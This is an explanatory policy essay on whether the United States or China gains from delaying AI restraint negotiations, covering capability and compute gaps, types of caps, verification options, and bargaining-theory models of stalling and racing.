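# Which side gains from delaying AI restraint talks when verification is available

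## Who is ahead, what would be capped, and what can be verified today?

Restraint talks are negotiations between governments on limiting the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The United States and China matter most because their companies are far ahead of everyone else's. The country whose best AI systems are more advanced would be the leader in the talks, and the other would be the laggard. They would negotiate a cap, which is any agreed limit on AI development, such as a ceiling on computing power or on what a system can do.

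A government can want a cap but prefer to sign it later. A leader might prefer to sign at once, while it is ahead, or to extend its lead first. A laggard might prefer to catch up before signing. Stalling means putting off a deal to get better terms later. It usually works against slowing AI down, though the two are easy to confuse. A government that stalls keeps its laboratories running in the meantime and gains from doing so. A government could also slow its own laboratories without negotiating with anyone.

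Which side gains from stalling depends on how large the lead is, whether it is growing or shrinking, what kind of cap is under discussion, and whether either side could check that the other obeys it.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States leads on all the broad measures, by margins that range from barely noticeable to sevenfold.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 came from the United States. In data that run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

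Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the US-China gap in scores has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. It also lists ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's top model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 54-point difference means voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 58% of the time, a margin many users would hardly notice.

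The estimate of a seven-month gap and the claim that the gap has "effectively closed" can both be right, because they rely on different tests. The clearest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which were Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch's method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and infers one underlying ability from all the results, so weakness on hard tests shows up in the score. On FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months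 older.

The measured gap also depends on whether test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found models with downloadable weights roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a model's Arena ranking partly reflects adaptation to the site.

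The lead is usually measured backward, as the time since the leader had what the laggard has now. It can also be measured forward, as the time the laggard will need to reach what the leader has now, which can be much longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 11 months after that launch on the national trend, or a little under nine months after it on the trends of the two fastest Chinese labs. The forward-looking figure is the useful one for a negotiator because it bears on how long a lead would last if the leader stopped, but it is a forecast and therefore involves guesswork.

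Many headline figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on December 3 and found when a public closed model first matched each one's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Reading this open-weight ranking as a ranking of countries would wrongly put the United States about three months behind China, because the best closed models are American. Since the best open models are Chinese, the open-closed gap is a rough stand-in for the national gap, but it misses any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed and any that an American company has not released. Raschka's figure also grows by a day every day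 until the next release. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it reached 93 because another 29 days had passed by December 3.

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power, however. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

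China stays within months of the United States on tests with a seventh of the computing power, partly because additional computing power improves results less than one might think. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, released that September. By these estimates, Grok 4 took 33 times as much computation, and it scored 147.4 against 145.3 for Qwen3-Max. Epoch labels both training figures speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide disparity. Another reason is diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries to the laggard. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China develops with domestic chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. The US-derived capabilities include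 those gained through smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Chips still matter. A lab with less computing power finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models on capability that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing capacity. The prediction about capability was early at best, but the one about computing capacity has held up well. Benchmarks show what one copy of a country's best model can do, so they don't capture how computing capacity affects the number of copies the country can run and how quickly it can build the next model.

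Calling one country "ahead" assumes that all are pursuing the same goal, which Brookings scholar Kyle Chan disputed before a congressional committee. Chan (2026) testified that Chinese policymakers are pursuing a "full-stack approach" that runs from chips to applications, rather than artificial general intelligence. A country could therefore trail on frontier models without regarding itself as losing.

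### Is the gap closing?

A side that is behind and hopes to get better terms by waiting needs the gap to shrink, so the gap's direction matters at least as much as its size. The evidence on direction is mixed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that describe rapid convergence in performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap between open and closed models is growing slightly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models catching up in cyber skills.

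| What the measure compares | Earlier reading | Later reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of Chinese and US models (Bloomberg Intelligence) | 10–15% (average over the previous year) | 6% (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills (UK institute, in The Decoder) | 6–10 months (early 2025) | 4–7 months (by mid-2026) | Narrower |
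| Moonshot's flagship and closed models, on the day of its release (Raschka) | 95 days (Kimi K3) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Narrower |
| Huawei's output of AI computing power as a share of Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | Under 4% (2026) | About 1% (2028, projected) | Wider |

Estimates of the gap still differed in the autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A week later, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber skills, at the upper end of the British range. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

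Gaps measured in percentage points are the most likely to mislead. Suppose two models score 60 and 75 on a test, and a year later their successors score 92 and 97. The gap has fallen from 15 points to five, but the laggard may need just as many months as before to close it, because both scores are nearing the maximum of 100. scaling01's projections show a version of this problem. The Chinese trend overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which stops at 100, but the trends never cross on the Epoch index, which has no upper limit.

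The time lag is probably short, mostly between three and eight months, and varies with each release without a clear trend. The gap in computing power is large and likely to grow. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

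American export policy partly determines how quickly China can catch up. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The present gap is also a poor guide to the gap under a slowdown, as tilmanr and Schaeffer stress, because China would then have fewer new American models to learn from.

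### Four kinds of cap

"A cap on AI" could mean at least four things, and they favor different parties. The two training runs above illustrate the differences if Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ operations) represents the United States and Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵) represents China.

Under a **freeze in place**, each side stops where it stands. The rule might bar each country from training a model with more computing power than its own largest run so far. The United States could then keep training at up to 5 × 10²⁶ operations and China at up to 1.5 × 10²⁵. This protects the leader on paper, but diffusion and cheating could erode the lead over time.

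Under an **equal ceiling**, both sides accept the same limit. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would make a model like Grok 4 illegal, while China could still expand its largest training run to almost seven times its current size. This protects the country that is behind, because the leader has to stop advancing. But if negotiators set the ceiling far above both countries' current levels, the leader can keep advancing for years before the limit affects it.

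**Limit on the rate of progress.** Both sides may continue, but slowly. Whom the limit favors depends on whether it allows growth by a percentage or by a fixed amount. Suppose the two countries' largest training runs start at 100 and 40 units. If each may grow by at most half each year, they can reach 225 and 90 after two years. The ratio is unchanged and the absolute difference has more than doubled, so this rule protects the leader. If each may instead add up to 50 units a year, they can reach 200 and 140, and the leader's advantage drops from 2.5 times to 1.4.

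A **ban above a capability threshold** forbids anyone from building or deploying a system with a specified dangerous ability, such as one that scores too high on a test of how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If neither side has crossed the threshold, the ban protects the laggard from losing a race to that ability and leaves the leader's advantage below the threshold intact. If only the leader has crossed it, only the leader has something to give up.

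The effect of a cap depends on what it measures as well as what kind of cap it is. A freeze on chip stocks would lock in an American advantage of about seven to one, while a freeze on the measured ability of models would lock in a lead of only a few months. American negotiators would therefore probably prefer to count chips, and Chinese negotiators would probably prefer almost any other measure.

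Better methods also weaken limits on computing power, because they extract more ability from the same number of operations. Even a perfectly enforced ceiling would therefore slow progress without stopping it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proof that a country trained its model with fewer than X operations does not show whether the rule deals with the danger that prompted it.

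### What could an inspector check?

Ready verification means that governments have tools and procedures they could use to check compliance soon after signing a deal. Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of what this would take, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. They consider only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared uses of chips accurately, and that it has no undeclared uses, either in known data centers or in hidden ones.

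Outsiders can already verify some computing capacity without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and supplies them with 170 megawatts of power. The estimate combines satellite images, a model that infers power from cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on chip supply and efficiency. These methods make a very large data center hard to hide. But cooling equipment indicates only how much computing a building can do, not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

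National totals are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The difference between those figures equals sixteen data centers the size of Horinger, and the middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Customs data offer some clues. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such data can show that chips are moving, but not where they are. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

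AI chips would be harder to count in China than in the United States, the current leader. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so most American chips are fairly easy to find. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that American law barred China from buying, so an amnesty for those chips might have to come before any count.

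If both governments consented, inspectors could immediately enter declared data centers, count the chips and interview staff, and the governments could set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement, and say interviews and national intelligence work are well precedented. These methods need little new technology, but they may never uncover a violation that only a few loyal engineers know about, and a state that wants to cheat will choose engineers it expects to stay silent.

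Training records are harder to verify. In the basic scheme, a developer hands over the code, the data and snapshots of the model saved during training. A small computing cluster that both governments trust repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that each snapshot leads to the next. Power meters or other sensors at the data center measure the total amount of computing, and the declared jobs have to add up to it. If they fall short, some computing went undeclared. Another approach uses network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared work.

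Engineers could fit some versions of these devices to existing chips, so a basic system seems plausible within a year or two if governments fund it now. That timing is a guess based on the considerable work that remains. Someone must still design or select the taps and sensors, build the trusted clusters, and put servers in enclosures that reveal tampering. Researchers also need a dependable way to spot code or data written to defeat a partial re-run, and a good model of how much power a correctly declared job should draw.

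Checks built into AI chips are still at the research stage. Many of these chips already have security features, such as secure boot, which lets only approved software start. In principle, similar features could log what a chip does and let an inspector analyze the log without seeing any secrets. The obstacle is that China would have to trust logs from chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust logs from chips designed by Huawei. Each side would therefore need a way to find backdoors in the other's hardware, and chips that fail that test might need replacing.

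Verifying a capability threshold requires access to companies' unreleased models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its official launch on April 7. An inspector who first saw the model at launch would have been six weeks late, and the whole lead in the contest may be three months.

Verification is largely available today for a coarse cap. Two governments that agreed to build no more giant data centers, or to keep declared sites below a fixed number of chips, could begin checking each other within months, using satellites, visits and informants. For a cap on training runs or on what models can do, the availability of verification is still an assumption. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices until research made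 substantial progress, and that many of the tools had yet to be "built or stress-tested". The assumption is weakest for hidden chips, because estimates of China's smuggled stock are uncertain by many times the thousands of chips that a violation would need.

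## When does waiting pay the leader, and when does it pay the laggard?

A government that could sign a cap today has to compare today's terms with those it expects later, and allow for what might go wrong in between. Political scientists worked out most of this logic by studying war, where failing to agree does obvious harm.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why two sides ever fight, since war is costly and both would do better to agree on its likely result in advance. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight over it instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range.

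If two countries don't sign a cap today, they will usually race for another year and perhaps sign one after that, which is much milder than going to war. But like war, racing is wasteful if it risks a disaster that would ruin both countries. There should therefore be terms that both prefer to racing, and the question is why they might not agree to them at once.

### Bargaining while power shifts

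One reason is that the two countries' relative strength may be changing. Suppose a rising country offers to restrain itself later if its declining rival keeps the peace now. Once the rising country is stronger, it could demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. This is called a commitment problem. Both countries would like the promise but know it is worthless, so the declining country may fight while its chances are still good.

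Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have done so anyway. In his account, a declining country starts such a war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

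In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose two countries are dividing a long stream of benefits worth 100. By fighting today, the declining country could secure 55 and the rising one 30, so peace saves 15. Next year the rising country will be able to take 50 by force, so it cannot credibly promise to leave its rival more than about 50. The declining country therefore fights today for 55, although both know that fighting wastes 15. If the rising country's share from fighting were going to rise by only 10, to 40, it could credibly offer about 60, and peace would hold.

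Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount that an agreement saves. In symbols, it breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining countries can each secure alone, B is the value of the whole stream, and δ, which is slightly below one, discounts the next period. In the example, the shift is 20 and the surplus is 15.

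The country that expects to grow stronger gains by delaying a settlement, and its rival gains by hurrying it. Unlike an ordinary peace treaty, an AI agreement that freezes both sides in place would, if it works, stop the rising country from growing stronger. A leader that is losing ground can therefore try to offer concessions for an early freeze instead of doing something drastic. Fearon described a similar option for the rising country, which may choose to limit the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack.

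### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a cap would create 100 units of value, which the two countries would divide according to their positions when they sign. Today the leader would get 60 and the laggard 40. The laggard is catching up, and in a year the split would be 50–50. Each month of racing carries a 1% chance that both countries lose everything.

The chance of getting through 12 such months is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. (*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a recent model of an AI pause, likewise converts 1% a month to about 11% a year.) Half the value in a year is therefore worth 44.3 units today to each country. The laggard waits because 44.3 is more than the 40 it would get by signing now, while the leader wants to sign now because it would get 60.

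At a risk of 2% a month, the chance of getting through the year falls to 78.5%. Waiting is then worth 39.2 to the laggard, so it would rather take 40 now. The break-even risk is about 1.84% a month, which gives the two countries an 80% chance of getting through the year and makes waiting worth 40 (80% of 50).

Now suppose the leader is pulling away, so that the split in a year would be 70–30. At a risk of 1% a month, the leader expects 62.0 from waiting and 60 from signing, so it waits. The laggard expects 26.6 from waiting and wants to sign. The leader's advantage from waiting disappears once the risk exceeds about 1.28% a month.

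| Split expected in a year (leader–laggard) | Monthly risk | Leader: sign now or wait | Laggard: sign now or wait | Who prefers to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1% | 60 or 44.3 | 40 or 44.3 | Laggard |
| 50–50 | 2% | 60 or 39.2 | 40 or 39.2 | Neither |
| 60–40 (no change) | 1% | 60 or 53.2 | 40 or 35.5 | Neither |
| 70–30 | 1% | 60 or 62.0 | 40 or 26.6 | Leader |
| 70–30 | 2% | 60 or 54.9 | 40 or 23.5 | Neither |

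The trend in the gap matters more than its size. If the chance of losing everything is 1% a month, a country gains by waiting a year only if its share will grow by more than about 12.8%. A laggard with 10 units that expects 20 next year should wait, because 20 units in a year are worth 17.7 today. A laggard with 48 units that expects no change should sign now, even though it has nearly caught up, because waiting a year would reduce the value of its 48 units to 42.5.

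Size still has some effect, because a gain of a few units is proportionally larger for a country with a small share. The laggard with 40 units needs to gain only 5.1 in the year to make waiting worthwhile, while the leader with 60 needs to gain 7.7. If neither expects to gain that much, both should sign at once. They cannot both gain by waiting if they have the same forecast, because all the value they could divide in a year is worth only 88.6 today.

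John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, reasoned like a side whose lead is growing. In a memo of June 1955, he argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reads the memo as a clear statement of the case for holding out despite the cost of the arms race.

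### An early deal that beats waiting for both

When the laggard is catching up, it refuses 40 units but should accept 45, because it can expect only 44.3 if the talks drag on for a year. The leader can expect the same 44.3 from waiting, so it should be willing to offer 45. Any split that gives the laggard between 44.3 and 55.7 units now is better for both sides than waiting. The width of that range, 11.4 units, equals the expected loss from a year of racing.

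An even split today would leave each side 5.7 units better off than an even split in a year. The laggard will not sign for 40 units today, so the leader cannot get 60, though its current position entitles it to that much and it may feel that an even split gives away 10. If the leader's advantage is growing instead, the laggard has to concede, and both sides do better than they would by waiting if they agree now to any split that gives the leader between 62.0 and 73.4 units.

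The laggard will demand more to sign today if it can keep gaining by waiting. Suppose it would add another 10 units every year. Signing after two years would be worth 47.1 to it today, but its best plan would be to wait four years and take 80 units, worth 49.4 today. By then the two countries would have faced a 38% risk of losing everything, and the leader's expected share would be down to 12.3. An even split on the first day would have been better for both.

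### Why such a deal may still fail

The leader would have to give the laggard at least 4.3 units more than its position earns, and the leader might not deliver. If it promises money, chips or access to its models in instalments, it may be tempted to stop delivering them once the laggard has shut down its largest training runs. The laggard can threaten to start racing again, but the threat weakens if its engineers have left or its data centers are being used for other work. A cautious laggard will therefore count only what it receives at signing.

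The leader, for its part, worries that the payment may make the laggard a tougher negotiator. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Chips are more like those islands than money is, because a country can use them to improve its position before the next round of talks.

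According to Powell, bargaining can continue if each such concession shifts power only a little, but it breaks down if a single concession shifts power a lot, as giving up a vital mountain pass might. In his version of the model, if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, war is certain only when a concession raises the recipient's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. By analogy, a leader could probably release chips safely in small batches, but handing over anything that let the laggard automate AI research in one step would be far riskier.

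The split also affects whether a deal lasts. Fearon shows that when two countries would suffer equally without an agreement, a lopsided agreement is harder to enforce, because the country with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. In the example, a 50–50 split is therefore safer than one that gives the laggard 44.4 units and leaves it almost indifferent between keeping the deal and racing again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an AI agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a country that abandons it also gives up that protection.

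A deal can also fail because each government has secrets. Suppose the laggard expects 50–50 in a year while the leader expects 70–30. At least one of them must be wrong, but the laggard will still demand at least 44.3 units and the leader at least 62.0. Those demands total 106.4 units and only 100 are available, so no split can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same forecast, so they could settle a disagreement over forecasts by showing each other their evidence, but each has reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have convinced them, since a weak Japan would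 have made the same claim, and revealing the war plan would have spoiled it.

The same difficulty would arise over AI, because laboratories often have better models than the ones they have released. A laggard would like to seem close behind even if it isn't. A leader that is pulling away would like to prove it, but a convincing demonstration might show the laggard how to follow. The leader can instead show its strength by stalling, since a country that is confident of its progress loses less by holding out. Revealing capabilities would not necessarily reduce competition. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that countries compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close.

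Powell thinks secrets are a poor explanation for long conflicts, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. After a few years of civil war, they usually know how strong their opponents are. Powell's objection is weaker for an AI race, because every unreleased model creates new secrets. Secrets could therefore hold up restraint talks for as long as the race continues.

A lead may also be hard to divide if what matters is being first, since only one country can be. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, because governments can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

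Powell also argues that an indivisible prize still leaves room for a deal. If a war would give one country the whole territory with 60% probability, both countries would do better to hold a lottery at the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so he treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Governments are unlikely to draw lots for leadership in AI. More realistically, the leader would keep its lead and compensate the laggard in some other way, which again requires promises that the laggard can believe. Doubt about promises is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome.

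Finally, a deal has running costs, such as inspections and staying ready to race again if the other side cheats. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to show that a country may choose a costly fight over a peace that is expensive to maintain. In the example, a deal that cost the two countries more than 11.4 units to maintain would be worse than a year's delay.

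These obstacles explain how a good deal can fail, but they do not predict which talks will fail. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining any single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

In the example, the terms of a deal follow each country's position when it signs. In bargaining theory, position matters because it affects what each side could get without a deal. Those two amounts set the ends of the bargaining range, and the final terms could fall anywhere between them. The governments could even adopt a rule that ignored position and made every deal 50–50, whenever they signed it. The laggard would then have no reason to stall, because 50 units now are better than 50 units after a risky year.

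It is also unclear how negotiators would measure each side's position. If the terms depended on chips, Washington would have the stronger reason to wait, because its lead in computing power is likely to grow. If they depended on benchmark scores, neither government would have a strong reason to stall, because the trend in scores is unclear.

The same lead could also be worth a little or a great deal, depending on how much the winner gains over the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents that gain as a number between 0 and 1, separate from the gap between two states, which affects each one's chance of winning. The 60–40 split in the example combines the gap and the gain, so it could change sharply even if the gap stayed the same, for instance if governments came to believe that the winner would take everything.

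Countries can stall even when nobody's position is changing. In Fearon's 1998 model, two countries choose between two deals, one better for each. Each holds out hoping the other will give in, and the country that suffers less from having no deal tends to hold out longer. In one of his calculations, both countries discount the future by 10% a year, and each country's yearly loss from having no deal is five times the yearly difference between the two deals. In the slowest case, they take an average of one year to agree. By his formula, halving the loss from having no deal would double the delay to two years.

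In the same model, the longer countries expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for good terms, because they will have to live with bad ones for longer. A cap that lasted only a few months might therefore be easier to negotiate, but it would also do much less.

The example also treats the trend as known. Suppose both governments think the split in a year will be either 50–50 or 70–30, and each must choose between signing now and waiting the full year. At a monthly risk of 1%, the laggard should wait only if it is more than 76% sure of 50–50, and the leader only if it is more than 88% sure of 70–30. If neither is that confident, both should sign now. Uncertainty about the trend therefore favors an early deal, as long as the two governments are about equally uncertain. An early deal is harder to reach when each is confident that the trend favors its own side.

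The monthly risk would probably not stay constant either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races to develop risky technology, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the technology unless it catches up. The danger would then increase as the laggard caught up and its bargaining position improved. A calculation based on today's risk would therefore understate the danger of stalling.

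Governments may not weigh the odds this carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers measured participants' willingness to take risks, then had them play a simulated race. Willingness to take risks did not significantly predict who chose unsafe development once the researchers accounted for each player's position in the race and the history of play. People in an experiment are not governments, but the result suggests a laggard might keep racing because it is behind, even when the risk should make it sign an agreement.

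The least realistic assumption may be that each country acts as a single decision-maker. Powell describes a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if its country fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may choose to fight even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it after they take over.

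His reasoning carries over to the example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the laggard's governing faction keeps 80% of the country's gains while it is in power and 20% if it loses power. It has a 50% chance of staying in power if it signs a cap, which its critics would call a surrender, and an 80% chance if it keeps racing. On average it would keep 50% of the country's gains from signing and 68% of the gains from waiting. An even split today is worth 25 units to the faction, and waiting is worth 30.1. The leader cannot close this gap by offering more, because it would concede at most 55.7 units, of which the faction could expect to keep only 27.8.

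## How does fear of catastrophe change each side's choice?

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a government with enough fear of losing control of superintelligence would pause out of self-interest. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human thinking in virtually all economically relevant work. They tested whether, as opponents of a pause commonly argue, neither country can risk stopping, however much it fears a disaster, because the other would carry on and win.

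### The race-or-pause model

Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. Their best choices depend on four quantities.

- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the size of the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic weight. It is zero when the countries are level.
- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − W.
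- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** (C) is how bad a loss of control would be, compared with how good a safe win would be. Both countries suffer it, whoever caused it.
- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck, since a higher σ gives the weaker country a better chance.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races adds 0.15 to its capability by skimping on safety, but it then has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, a risk it would avoid by pausing.

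The 15% is a judgment based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of roughly 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

"Pause" here is closer to careful development than to a cap that stops it. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely.

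### One case worked through

Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), luck matters little (σ = 0.1), and losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good (C = 3). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.50.

If one country races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%. Winning is now worth only 0.40 to it on average (0.85 minus 15% of 3), so racing is worth 0.33. The country that paused keeps an 18% chance of a safe win but faces a 12% chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −0.19.

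| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race would both be stable, although both countries would prefer the pause.

Two thresholds in the appendix to the model show when this changes. The laggard sticks to a mutual pause only if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

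The leader pauses even against a racing laggard only if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85, and B is 0.15/σ, or 1.5. With these numbers, the thresholds are 5.18P − 1 for the laggard and 19.73(1 − P) − 1 for the leader. At parity, a feared loss of 3 is above the laggard's threshold of 1.6 and below the leader's threshold of 8.9.

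### Four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (both would pause if each were sure of the other), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The formulas place them as follows, with W and σ unchanged.

| Leader's gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
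| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9: Trust | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3: Trust | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6: Subversion | C above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | 0–3.9: Subversion | C above 3.9 |

A race is more likely when the two countries are nearly equal, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. It raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the country is level with its rival. A leader that is 0.3 ahead would gain only about four points, from 95% to 99%, which is not worth a 15% risk of losing control.

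A large lead does not discourage the laggard from racing in the same way. At a gap of 0.3, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%. The laggard has almost nothing to lose by trying, so stopping it takes more fear of catastrophe than it would at parity.

The paper's claim that preemption dominates near parity is roughly right. At exact parity, a mutual race can persist up to a feared loss from catastrophe of 8.9, higher than at any other lead, but above 1.6 the countries could avoid it if they trusted each other. A race is hardest to avoid when the leader is about 0.13 ahead, where it is the only stable outcome up to a feared loss of 3.1. That lead is slightly smaller than the 0.15 a laggard gains by cutting corners.

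These boundaries change a good deal under other assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a feared cost of about 0.8 is enough to make a mutual pause possible at parity. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the necessary cost rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

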